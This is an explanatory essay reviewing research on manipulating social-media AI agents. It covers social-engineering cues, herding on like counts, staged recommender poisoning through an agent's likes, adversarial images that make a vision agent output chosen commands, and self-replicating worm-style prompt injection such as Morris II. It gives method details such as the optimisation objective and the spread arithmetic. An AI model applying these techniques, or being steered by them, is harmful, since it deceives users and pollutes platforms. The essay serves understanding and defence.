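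Commands had inconsistent effects. They worked very well on Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was choosing products, but Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly slightly more often when a worse product came with a command. In the tests with papers, appeals to authority reduced every model's accuracy more than commands did. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of Moltbook that also found social engineering more effective than explicit injection.

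Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on job applicants before any cue was added ranges from 56.5% to 91.0% across the rows of the published results, though one would expect it to be roughly constant. The paper is also inconsistent about two of the model's losses. Its text gives the largest loss on papers as 32.5 points instead of 38, and the printed accuracies for the choice of popular products imply a loss of 28.5 points instead of 24.5.

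The cues matter only when the options are close in quality. When GPT-4o chose between applicants, an authority cue lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% if the other applicants missed one criterion. If they missed two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A cue is therefore unlikely to make the hydrologist's agent prefer gibberish to a careful analysis. But many of the ten posts in her feed will be similar in quality, and a line about popularity could decide which of those gets the like. Xing and colleagues developed a method for earning likes that uses this kind of sensitivity.

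Reasoning before answering offered limited protection. Tang and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason step by step. The reasoning version chose products more accurately without a popularity cue (87.5% against 82.5%), but both scored 66.5% with one. A warning to watch for such cues helped more, reducing GPT-4o's accuracy loss from popularity cues on products from 19.5 points to 8.5, and from authority cues on papers from 10.0 points to 3.5.

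### How agents respond to like counts

Most social platforms show how many likes a post has, so an agent may see a popularity cue on every post it reads. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 agents running a small Qwen model. An agent could like, repost or quote each post, or just read it.

Agents engaged far more with popular posts. With seven posts per visit, the odds of engagement were about 102 times higher for each one-unit rise on the study's logarithmic popularity scale. But the counts came from the agents' own choices, not random assignment, so a post could have collected likes both early and late because it was well written. The figure therefore does not show how many extra likes an attacker would gain by inflating a count.

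The simulation varied what agents read about normal behaviour in their system prompt. Likes made up 14.5% to 24.8% of all actions when the prompt described liking as the usual response, compared with 4.1% to 9.5% when it described no norm. Reposts rose from under 0.2% to between 1.6% and 5.5% when the prompt described reposting as usual. An attacker cannot edit the system prompt, and the simulation did not test whether a post that says "everyone here reposts this" has a similar effect.

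*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that visible counts change agents' choices. The study adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs by unknown bands and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran 13 models in many separate "worlds", with 168,480 agents in total. In some worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Each model also had one world without these counts.

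To measure how far the counts changed the outcome, the researchers compared each song's share of all recommendations in a world with counts, *p*ᵢ, with its share in the world without them, *q*ᵢ:

D = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds and grows as the shares diverge. The worlds diverged significantly with every model, even when the songs appeared in random order and only the counts could have influenced the agents. With random order, D was on average about nine times as large as in the human experiment. It was four times as large when the most recommended songs came first. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its popularity in the world without counts did, which suggests that a few early votes can have a lasting effect.

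People in the original experiment gradually corrected early mistakes in 15 of 16 worlds, but the language models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked, so Hashemi and colleagues treat it as qualitative.

More capable models followed the crowd less. GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs were at the top, while the models without a reasoning mode diverged from that level about three times as far as the reasoning models did. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the heartbeat experiment, ran without a reasoning mode.

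### How agents respond to disagreement

Comments, unlike like counts, can contradict what a model would otherwise say. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 openly available models a question, then asked again after telling them that four other models agreed on a different answer. When those four were wrong, the models changed 22.8% of their correct answers to general-knowledge questions, 54.8% on difficult science questions and 71.0% on obscure facts. With only one wrong peer, they changed 11.2%, 36.5% and 42.5% of their correct answers, respectively.

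Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. Among answers that the model had kept when one peer disagreed, the rate falls to 14.7% for general knowledge and 34.4% for science. A model's knowledge of the subject predicted how often it gave in, but its size did not. Models gave in most often where they could not work out the answer themselves.

Peers were slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason, but less persuasive when they expressed certainty. Adding one correct dissenter among the wrong peers lowered the rate of abandoned general-knowledge answers by 7.5 percentage points. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to what the dissenter said, not to the break in unanimity. The doubting comment in the heartbeat experiment may also have worked by giving the agent a reason to reconsider.

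*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that both the number of hostile peers and their apparent expertise sway an agent's decision. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models acting as auditors estimated a figure in a company's accounts, and someone then challenged the estimate without giving evidence. A challenge from a senior partner shifted the average estimate in nine of 12 model configurations, and one from a colleague of equal rank did so in seven. When the company's finance chief pushed for the figure that management preferred, the GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet models never gave way, but Haiku did in about a third of trials.

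So the stronger models discount a speaker who obviously has something to gain, but an attacker on a social network can hide this interest by using accounts that look like satisfied users. It is less clear how much using several accounts adds beyond repetition. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that agents in a synthetic network picked up wording from their feed, but that spreading a message over several sources had no reliable advantage when agents saw the message equally often.

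### Security failure or ordinary credulity

One could call the heartbeat attack a security failure. A stranger's text ends up in a file that the agent loads along with its owner's instructions, and nothing marks the text as a stranger's. The owner never agreed to this and cannot see it happening. On this view, the solution is to change the software, for example by running background tasks in a separate session and recording the source of each saved note. Zhang and colleagues suggest both changes but did not test them.

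Another possible explanation is that the agent was too trusting. It read a forum where several people vouched for a piece of software, and it believed them. People often do the same, and their memories have a similar weakness. Psychologists have found that people confuse what they witnessed with what others told them, and that a claim from an unreliable source can gain influence once they forget where it came from. If this explanation is right, the agent needs better judgement, which rearranging its files won't provide.

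The experiments suggest that the problem is partly credulity and partly a security failure. The credulity shows in the same-session test, where agents were misled in 47% of trials even though the full thread, including the names and roles of the accounts, could still be in the context when they answered. The security failure happens afterwards, when the claim outlasts the session and reaches the owner without its source. Recording the source would let the owner check the claim, but the same-session result gives reason to doubt that it would make the agent much more careful.

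A separate session can keep a post's false claim out of the agent's later advice, but it cannot prevent a bad like, because the agent reads and likes the post in the same run.

Making an agent less credulous can also make it reject true corrections, which tests with only false claims cannot detect. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong and how often it corrects a wrong answer when they are right. They tried five ways of prompting models to resist pressure while still answering immediately. Each one that significantly improved the first measure worsened the second. With the strongest method from earlier research, which prompts the model to reflect, the model kept correct answers on general knowledge 7.9 percentage points more often but accepted corrections 15.3 points less often.

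The sceptical persona may have the same drawback. It did very well in the heartbeat experiment, but every thread there promoted something false or unsafe. If a moderator and four users had warned of a real flaw in a program, the sceptical agent might have dismissed them too. The hydrologist wants her agent to notice when several colleagues recommend a good paper, so she can't tell it to ignore what other people think.

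Letting the model reason before it answered was the only method that avoided this trade-off, and only on questions the model could work out for itself. On those questions, the model kept 7.2 points more correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On difficult science and obscure facts, reasoning had the same trade-off as the other methods. It is therefore reasonable to tell an agent to check a software version against the public advisories, or to judge a post on groundwater by its argument. But the agent has no comparable way to check whether four approving accounts belong to four different people. The platform can check this much better because it can see when and from where those accounts registered.

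## How can one like change what the agent sees next?

The platform also determines which posts an agent reads. In the heartbeat experiment, the researchers showed the agent the false thread directly, but an attacker trying to reach the hydrologist's agent through her feed needs the recommender system to select the attacker's posts. Many recommender systems learn from an account's likes, so the posts her agent likes affect which ones it sees later. Xing and colleagues studied an attack that exploits this feedback. The agent likes a few of the attacker's harmless-looking posts, and the system responds by showing it more posts of that kind, which the attacker also wrote.

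### How a like enters the score

A recommender system can use embeddings to compare texts. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The numbers define an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Xing and colleagues used TwHIN-BERT, a model trained on more than seven billion tweets, to compute an embedding for each post and one for the user's profile description.

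The simulated recommender system gives each post *p* the score

score(*p*) = sim(*p*, *u*) × (1 + mean of sim(*p*, *q*)),

where *u* is the user's profile, sim is cosine similarity, and the mean covers the posts *q* that the user liked most recently, normally the last five. Before the first like, the score is just the similarity to the profile.

Suppose a post about aquifers has a similarity of 0.80 to the hydrologist's profile and a post about flood insurance has 0.78. Each of the last five posts her agent liked has a similarity of 0.64 to both. The aquifer post scores 0.80 × 1.64 = 1.312 and the insurance post 0.78 × 1.64 = 1.279. Her agent then likes a post with a similarity of 0.95 to the insurance post and 0.64 to the aquifer post. This like replaces the oldest of the five in the mean. The insurance post now scores 0.78 × 1.702 = 1.328, ahead of the aquifer post, which stays at 1.312.

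One like was enough here because the two posts were close. After five such likes, a post that resembled the liked posts as closely as the insurance post does would overtake the aquifer post even if its similarity to her profile were 0.68.

### How a chain of posts enters the feed

The attacker starts with ordinary posts that closely match the user's profile and has a language model rewrite each of them in stages. Stage 1 posts are almost as close to the profile as the originals. Each later stage is a little further from the profile but still resembles the stage before it. The attacker publishes everything at once. Stage 1 posts get into the feed because they match the profile. Once the agent has liked some of them, stage 2 posts score higher because they resemble the liked posts, and likes for stage 2 then raise the scores of stage 3 posts.

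A theorem in *The Like Trap* gives conditions under which this is certain to work. Let *c* be the cut-off, meaning the similarity to the profile of the last clean post that still qualifies for the feed, and let *s*ₙ be the similarity of stage *n* to the profile. The conditions are:

- Stage 1 is above the cut-off.
- The posts within a stage are nearly alike.
- Posts in stages *n* and *n* + 1 have a similarity to each other of at least *c*(1 + *c* *s*ₙ)/*s*ₙ₊₁ − 1.
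- The last stage has a similarity to the profile of at least *c*/(2 − *c*²).

The condition on neighbouring stages comes from comparing two scores. If all recent likes went to stage *n*, a poisoned post from the next stage scores *s*ₙ₊₁ × (1 + its similarity to stage *n*). The theorem assumes that clean posts lie evenly around the profile in all directions, so a clean post resembles a liked post only to the extent that both resemble the profile. A clean post at the cut-off therefore scores *c* × (1 + *c* *s*ₙ). The poisoned post gets in if it scores at least as high.

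The table shows this calculation for a cut-off of 0.8 and five stages at 0.87, 0.8225, 0.775, 0.7275 and 0.68, an example from Xing and colleagues.

| Step between stages | Score of a clean post at the cut-off | Similarity needed between the two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 to 0.8225 | 1.357 | 0.65 |
| 0.8225 to 0.775 | 1.326 | 0.71 |
| 0.775 to 0.7275 | 1.296 | 0.78 |
| 0.7275 to 0.68 | 1.266 | 0.86 |

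The posts at 0.8225 are above the cut-off and would qualify without any likes. Those at 0.775 and below need earlier likes to qualify, and the further they are from the profile, the more closely they must resemble what the agent has just liked.

An attacker needs at least one intermediate stage. A direct step from 0.87 to 0.68 would require a similarity of 0.995 between the two posts, but the angles allow at most 0.95. With one stage in between, at 0.775, the required similarities are 0.75 and 0.91. Both are possible, so three stages would be enough in this example.

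The attacker's reach is limited however many stages he adds. Since no similarity exceeds 1, likes can at most double a post's score. With a cut-off of 0.8, a post cannot enter this way if its similarity to the profile is below 0.8/1.36, or about 0.59. The limit also depends on the size of the platform. Among millions of posts, the hundredth best match for the hydrologist would probably be much closer to her profile than among 2,000. If the cut-off were 0.95, the limit would be 0.87, and the chain could reach only 0.08 below the cut-off instead of 0.21. A platform that considers more than 100 candidates would have a lower cut-off.

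These numbers are rough because the proof assumes the clean posts are very close to the profile, and a similarity of 0.8 is not. Real posts also cluster by topic, so likes for an attacker's posts about floods would also raise other people's posts about floods, which compete for the same places.

### The simulation

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the social media simulator that Xing and colleagues adapted. The simulator can run up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit, but Xing and colleagues ran only one at a time. Their experiment used 50 user profiles, about 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 poisoned ones, 40 for each of five stages. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts chosen at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Any post it liked left the pool, and the agent had no memory of earlier rounds.

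For each profile, the attacker's software had to produce posts at five exact distances from it. GPT-5.4 nano wrote candidate posts, each using one of the five changes described earlier, such as a sharper opening or a hint of popularity. The software measured how similar each candidate was to the profile, then added words from the profile to candidates that were too far away and removed some from those that were too close. It then discarded candidates that did not resemble the rest of their stage or the stage before.

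Six models took the role of the victim, and the table gives averages over the 50 profiles. The second column shows the first round in which at least five of the ten posts came from the last stage. The third shows the number of poisoned posts that became candidates only because of earlier likes, since their similarity to the profile was too low to qualify them.

| Model | First feed with half its posts from the last stage | Posts that entered through likes | Of these, liked |
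|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | round 179 | 57.3 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | round 188 | 47.7 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | round 209 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | round 222 | 68.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | round 234 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | round 247 | 54.6 | 36.6 |

An agent that reads its feed every half hour completes 179 to 247 rounds in about four to five days, while one that reads it every four hours takes at least a month. The stages appeared in the intended order with all six models. The paper also gives an average of 185 rounds for GPT-5.4 nano with the same settings, so differences of 20 rounds between models mean little.

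"Half the feed" describes a single round and may not last. The last stage had only 40 posts, so even if all of them were among the 100 candidates, the agent would see an average of four per round. Five or more can appear by chance much earlier, in about one round in 40 if 20 of the candidates come from the last stage. The number of posts that entered through likes is better evidence, and it is substantial at 48 to 68 out of 200.

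The result also held for other collections of posts. Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the profiles and four further sets of about 2,500 posts each. The average round of the first half-filled feed ranged from 146 to 262, and 23% to 46% of the poisoned posts entered through likes.

Xing and colleagues then changed parts of the system to see whether the like effect was responsible. When they gave past likes more weight in the score, the later stages appeared earlier. These stages also appeared earlier with a history of one or five likes, but somewhat later again with ten or 20. A long history still contains many likes of early-stage posts, which favour more posts from those stages. Moving the last stage further from the profile, from 0.12 to 0.15 below the cut-off, reduced the number of its posts that entered through likes from 20.0 to 13.7.

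In one variation, the agent saw a list of posts it had recently liked. The later stages arrived sooner when its prompt described a preference for similar posts, but later when the prompt described a preference for novelty, which also led to far fewer posts entering through likes.

### Did the agents prefer the poisoned posts?

The next table shows the percentage of posts each model liked for each change the attacker made. The last column gives the rate for clean posts among the 100 closest to the profile.

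| Model | Signals expertise | Added explanation | Hint of popularity | Sharper opening | Cleaner layout | Clean posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 30.1 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.8 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 13.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.4 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
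| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Four of the models liked every kind of poisoned post more often than clean ones, and GPT-5.4 mini liked them two to three times as often. A sentence that signals expertise worked best on four models. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano liked poisoned posts about as often as clean ones.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. The attacker rewrote the clean posts that best matched the profile and put words from the profile near the beginning, so an agent told to act in line with that profile had reasons besides style to like the rewritten posts.

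The attack worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano anyway. An agent doesn't have to prefer an attacker's posts, as long as it likes enough of them to fill its recent history. How many posts a model likes may therefore matter more than which posts it prefers. The attacker's posts filled half the feed soonest for Qwen, which liked the most posts, and last for Llama, which liked few. GPT-5.4 mini doesn't fit this pattern.

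### How much the chain contributes

When Xing and colleagues published only the last stage of posts, without the earlier stages meant to prepare for it, the posts still appeared for 40 of the 50 users. With more stages, they appeared for all 50. Xing and colleagues explain that the poisoned posts are rewritten versions of clean posts, so the agent's likes for the clean originals already raise the poisoned posts' scores. An attacker could therefore skip much of the work by imitating posts that a user's agent already likes. The earlier stages may still matter for posts that resemble nothing in the ordinary feed, which this experiment did not include.

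Part of the effect may also come from removing liked posts from the pool. At a like rate of 10%, an agent that sees 4,000 posts over 400 rounds removes about 400 of the 2,200 posts in the pool. The best matches for its profile go first and worse matches move up, with or without a bonus for past likes. Xing and colleagues found that the later stages arrived sooner with a short like history than with none, so past likes do speed up the process. But the rounds listed in the results table reflect both the bonus and the removal of liked posts, and so do the counts of posts that entered through likes if the cut-off was fixed at the start.

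The attacker's gain is also less clear than the word "poisoned" suggests. In the main experiment, the rewritten posts kept the originals' topic, claims, and named people and organisations. The attacker's versions of ordinary posts crowded out other people's posts, which is useful to someone who wants attention. Xing and colleagues also describe a version that gradually shifts the topic towards a post the attacker chooses, such as an advertisement or a false claim, but they report no results for it. It is therefore unknown whether this method can lead an agent that likes posts about aquifers to like one about a cryptocurrency.

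### The test with OpenClaw

Xing and colleagues repeated the 400 rounds for all 50 profiles with an OpenClaw agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash. In each round the agent could like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing. Each round was a new session, so the agent had no memory of its previous choices. The paper reports, in a chart, that poisoned posts again took up a large part of the feed.

The test had little in common with everyday use of OpenClaw. The skill file for the task described the test as a poison experiment and had the agent report the share of poisoned posts after each round. It also included a warning against always doing nothing when something looked suspicious. These instructions could have distorted the result by making the agent more cautious or more compliant. The test shows that the agent software didn't prevent the effect, but it adds no evidence about real recommender systems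 because the posts came from the simulator.

Memory might change the outcome in either direction. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) describes agents in the default version of OASIS as short-sighted because they reflect little on the long term and learn little from feedback. An agent with a record of the past week could notice that its feed had become repetitive. It could also take the record as evidence of what its owner likes and keep liking similar posts.

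### From the simulator to real platforms

To study similarity on its own, Xing and colleagues removed several other factors. The formula that Yang and colleagues published for the simulated X has no term for past likes. It multiplies a post's similarity to the user by a factor for recency and a factor for the author's followers:

score = ln((271.8 − age)/100) × max(1, log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1)) × similarity.

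The recency factor is 1 for a new post and falls to zero at an age of about 172. If age is measured in the simulator's time steps and the agent reads one feed per step, a post published at the start would have a recency factor of zero by round 179, when last-stage posts fill half the feed of the fastest model. The attacker would then have to publish each stage when the agent is ready for it, rather than all at once. The experiment also added no new posts from other people to the pool.

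The follower factor is 1 for accounts with up to 999 followers and 2 for an account with a million. The larger account's posts would therefore get double the score, which is as much as likes could achieve if every liked post were identical to the post being scored. An attacker with new accounts would compete against posts with this advantage. OASIS also fills part of the feed with posts from accounts the user follows, ranked by likes, so a stranger's posts don't appear there.

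Real platforms combine similarity with other methods. Xing and colleagues cite engineering reports from Pinterest, Instagram and Twitter as evidence that real systems use similarity, but they acknowledge that people outside the companies generally don't know the exact formulas.

X has published some of its code. xAI's *X algorithm* explains that the For You feed combines posts from followed accounts with posts from elsewhere on the platform. To find the posts from elsewhere, the system turns the user's features and engagement history into an embedding and retrieves the posts whose embeddings match it best, according to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X dropped its hand-written rules for judging relevance and that the ranking relies on a model that takes in the user's likes, replies and shares. A like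 on X therefore becomes part of the history that determines which posts the user sees later.

Exploiting it on X would be harder than in the simulation, where the attacker computes the user's embedding from a public biography. On X, the embedding depends on a history that outsiders can see only in part. The blogger nisalrenuja, who examined the code, says it is built from types of action, the time a user spent on a post and hashes of past posts. A hash identifies a post without representing its content. If the system represents past posts mainly by their hashes, an attacker can't set a post's distance from a user by changing a few words and measuring again. An agent that fetches posts through the programming interface may also leave no normal record of time spent on them.

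Platforms also have their own reasons to rely less on likes. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to its video recommendations that adds survey answers about users' true interests to signals such as likes and watch time. If the hydrologist answered such a survey herself, her answers would counteract the likes her agent had given in her name.

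On a forum with a common ranking, a like moves the post for every reader, including people. OASIS imitates Reddit with a ranking formula Reddit once disclosed, which adds the base-10 logarithm of a post's net upvotes to its submission time in seconds divided by 45,000. A second net upvote therefore raises a post as much as submitting it 3 hours and 46 minutes later would. For a post with 100 net upvotes, one more has the same effect as submitting it about three minutes later, so early votes matter most. An attacker on such a forum can do without a profile of the hydrologist if he has some agents that vote soon after he posts.

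### Older attacks on recommender systems

People tried to manipulate recommendations long before language models could read them. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested how fake users could promote films on MovieLens, a recommendation site run by their research group. They added up to 100 fake users to a dataset of about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Each fake user gave 22 target films the highest rating and rated all the other films too. The more sophisticated fake users rated each of the other films close to its public average, so that their ratings resembled those of many real people.

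One of the algorithms that Lam and Riedl tested recommends what similar users enjoyed. With 100 of the sophisticated fake users, the target films appeared nineteen times as often in people's top 40, rising from about half a film per list to about 11. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote. Another algorithm, which recommends films similar to those a person already rated highly, resisted the attacks much better, and its largest increase was 229%. The overall accuracy of the recommendations hardly changed in any of the attacks, so an operator who monitored only accuracy might have missed them.

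Lam and Riedl expected attacks on selected users to be more effective and harder to detect than attacks on everyone. *The Like Trap* describes such an attack, with every poisoned post written for one profile. Later researchers also studied attacks that add false activity to a particular user's history. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) simulates a trending topic where attackers post malicious comments and likes determine which comments appear first. Its language models imitate human users, and the harm it studies is to people.

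When the user is a language model, the attacker doesn't have to fake any likes, because the hydrologist's agent supplies them from a genuine account with a normal history. Lam and Riedl suggest checking for accounts with implausibly many ratings, but neither this check nor other methods of detecting fake users would flag her account. These methods would have to examine the accounts that wrote the posts, and an attacker could spread 200 posts over many accounts.

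An attacker can also test posts on a model before publishing them. If he knows or guesses which model the agent uses, he can run it on his own computer or through its public interface, show it thousands of drafts and keep the ones that work. He can't do this with the hydrologist herself. He may not need to know exactly which model the agent uses, because in a comparison of different writers, the posts by GPT-5.4 nano worked best on all the victim models.

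This kind of feedback existed before AI agents and affects people too. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which a recommender system showed people manipulated predictions of how much they would like a film, and the participants shifted their own ratings towards the predictions. Those ratings could then influence what the system recommended to others. Xing and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether a person who liked as many posts would be harder to steer. But a person who sees the same few posts reworded day after day may get bored and stop liking them, while an agent without memory reads each one as if for the first time.

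## Can a post take over an agent through an image, or spread itself from agent to agent?

The attacks described so far use words, but many posts include a picture, which agents that operate a browser or desktop see in their screenshots. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of a picture in a post on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. People would hardly notice the change, but a model that saw the picture output commands the researchers had chosen. If such a command made the agent repost the picture, other agents would see it too, and the post could spread without further work by the attacker. A post made only of words could also spread this way.

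### How an altered picture produces a command

A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The Bluesky picture is 900 by 900 pixels, so it is stored as about 2.4 million numbers. A person won't notice if each number changes slightly, but the model computes its output from all of them, so many small changes can have a large combined effect. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate which changes make a chosen output more likely.

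The researchers looked for the change δ that minimises

−log P(*y* | text, screenshot + δ), with |δ| ≤ 25 inside the picture and δ = 0 everywhere else.

Here *y* is the complete command, and P is the probability that the model outputs it, given the text in its context and the altered screenshot. The expression gets smaller as this probability rises. The limit of 25 keeps the change hard to see, and δ is zero outside the picture because the attacker controls only their own post.

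The software between the screen and the model also limits how the picture can be altered. It resizes the screenshot, so the change has to work after resizing. A screen parser also draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements, and gives the model a list of them. The altered picture must not change these boxes, or the model would receive different input from what the researchers used in their calculation.

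### The tests on a Bluesky page

The target agent used an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, and ran in a Windows test environment. One altered picture made the agent cause a memory overflow on its computer, and another made it open a pornographic website.

A picture fitted to one task and one screen worked every time in that situation but never on a different screen. The researchers therefore fitted each picture to 12 tasks and 12 screens at once, then tested it on new tasks and screens. The table shows the success rates when the model always picks the most probable next token (deterministic output) and when it draws each token according to its probability (random sampling).

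| Test | Memory overflow: deterministic | Memory overflow: sampled | Website: deterministic | Website: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks and screens | 100% | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| The same, with a different screen parser | 62% | 29% | 98% | 71% |
| New screens, after the agent found the site itself | 67% | 45% | 42% | 38% |

A trial counted as a success only if the output matched the command exactly, which helps explain why sampling lowers the rates. The researchers stopped adjusting a picture once the model gave every token of the command a probability above 99%. The memory-overflow command has 33 tokens, so if each had a probability of exactly 99%, the model would output the whole command about 72% of the time (0.99³³).

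In the last row, the user asked for a summary of the latest Bluesky posts, and the agent had to open a browser and go to the site. By the time it got there, its context also contained a record of its earlier steps, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

An attacker on the real Bluesky would face further obstacles. The researchers inserted the picture into screenshots instead of uploading it, so the tests don't show whether the change would survive the compression that platforms commonly apply to uploads. They also always put the altered picture in the first post of the feed.

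Neither command involves a like or a repost. Aichberger and colleagues argue that a picture could make agents share it, and they call this possibility the first demonstration of a computer worm for such agents. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. But they leave the details to future work, and their appendix lists only the two commands in the table. None of their tests had one agent post the picture for a second agent to find.

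A repost takes only a few clicks, so the command for it could be as short as the two tested. But those two work regardless of the feed's layout, while a repost command has to click in the right place, which depends on where the post appears on the screen. The attack also requires an agent that looks at pictures. If the hydrologist's agent fetches only the text of posts, its model never receives the altered pixels.

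### Pictures and models the attacker can't copy

The attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the change, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release copies of their main models. The attacker would have to fit the picture to an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one.

The Llama tests suggest this is difficult. Aichberger and colleagues fitted one desktop background image to three Llama models at once, and it worked on each in at least 92% of trials. It never worked on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter base model, even though the instruction-trained version of that model was among the three. The researchers cite two earlier studies that found the same limit.

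Several papers from 2026 go further, but none fully fills the gap. *AgentHijack* (2026) attacks agents through a picture on a web page and counts an attack as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, such as having a service switched off. But its main experiments fit each picture to the model under attack. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with pictures fitted to other models. Each model saw one screenshot and chose one place to click, and the paper warns that this does not measure the risk for an agent working through many steps. The three models are also several generations old.

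Other researchers alter pictures so that a model misreads what they show, which seems to transfer to other models more easily than an exact command. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports altered pictures that mislead leading commercial models about their content or get past image moderation. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses stand-in models to create pictures that make an agent's memory system write a false caption, which the agent later relies on. In an earlier experiment by Chen Henry Wu and colleagues, attacks that changed less than 5% of a web page's pixels succeeded against web agents 67% of the time, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Letting the agent reflect or explore more options made some of these attacks more successful.

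An attacker who only wants a like may not need an exact command. If the hydrologist's agent mistakes an advertisement for a diagram of an aquifer, it may follow her instruction and like the post. This is an inference, since these experiments measured clicks, captions and completed attacks, not likes.

### When a post keeps spreading

Suppose a post causes some of the agents that read it to repost it. Let *n* be the number of agents that read each repost and *p* the share of those that repost it in turn. Each repost then leads to an average of

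R = *n* × *p*

further reposts. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the post dies out. If R is above 1, the number of reposts grows.

When R is near 1, a small increase in the share of readers that comply makes a large difference. If each repost has 40 readers and 2% of them comply, R is 0.8. One repost then leads to an average of 0.8 reposts in the next round, 0.64 in the one after, and 5 in total, including the first. If 3% comply, R is 1.2. The twentieth round has 38 reposts on average, and the total by that point is about 225. If every agent reads its feed each half hour, 20 rounds take about ten hours.

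Even with R at 1.2, a post can die out by chance. The probability that none of the first 40 readers reposts it is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. If the agents act independently, about 68% of chains that begin with a single repost eventually die out, including those that end with the first 40 readers. An attacker who starts ten separate chains reduces the probability that all of them die out to 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%.

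### Why *n* and *p* don't stay constant

The average share doesn't show how models differ. Suppose 3% of agents run a model that always complies, and the rest run models that never do. If the vulnerable agents are evenly spread, each repost still reaches 1.2 of them on average, but the post can never take over more than 3% of all agents. In a community where 30% run the vulnerable model, R would be 12. Altered pictures probably spread best in such a community, because they work on the models the attacker fitted them to.

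The number of readers also varies widely between accounts. If a post persuades the agent of a popular account to repost it, and 10,000 agents read that account, a 2% repost rate produces 200 new reposts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that the threshold for spread falls towards zero in scale-free networks, where a few accounts have very many connections. A post can therefore spread even when accounts average only 40 readers.

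Feed ranking can raise *n* if early likes bring a repost to many strangers, and the attacker's own accounts could supply those likes. High like counts may also raise *p*, as the song experiment suggests. A post's R could then start at 0.8 and rise above 1 once the post looks popular, though ranking by recency works against older posts.

Removing duplicates slows the spread. If the platform shows each account a post only once, readers who have already seen it don't count towards *n*. When half of the 40 readers have seen the post before, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Agents that have already reposted it don't count either, so even in a well-mixed network, growth at an initial R of 1.2 stops once about 17% of the agents have reposted it.

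Without duplicate removal, an agent may read the same post several times, which probably raises *p* somewhat, though by less than independent readings would.

### The first self-copying attacks

In 2024, before OpenClaw existed, researchers built attacks that copy themselves between language models. Cohen and colleagues wrote an email whose text made an AI email assistant leak personal data and include the same text in the messages it sent. They called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. According to IBM's Korean-language article on Morris II, the attack worked with instructions written as text and with instructions hidden in a picture. The researchers tested it in a controlled environment, not on any public email assistant, and IBM says nobody had found it in real use.

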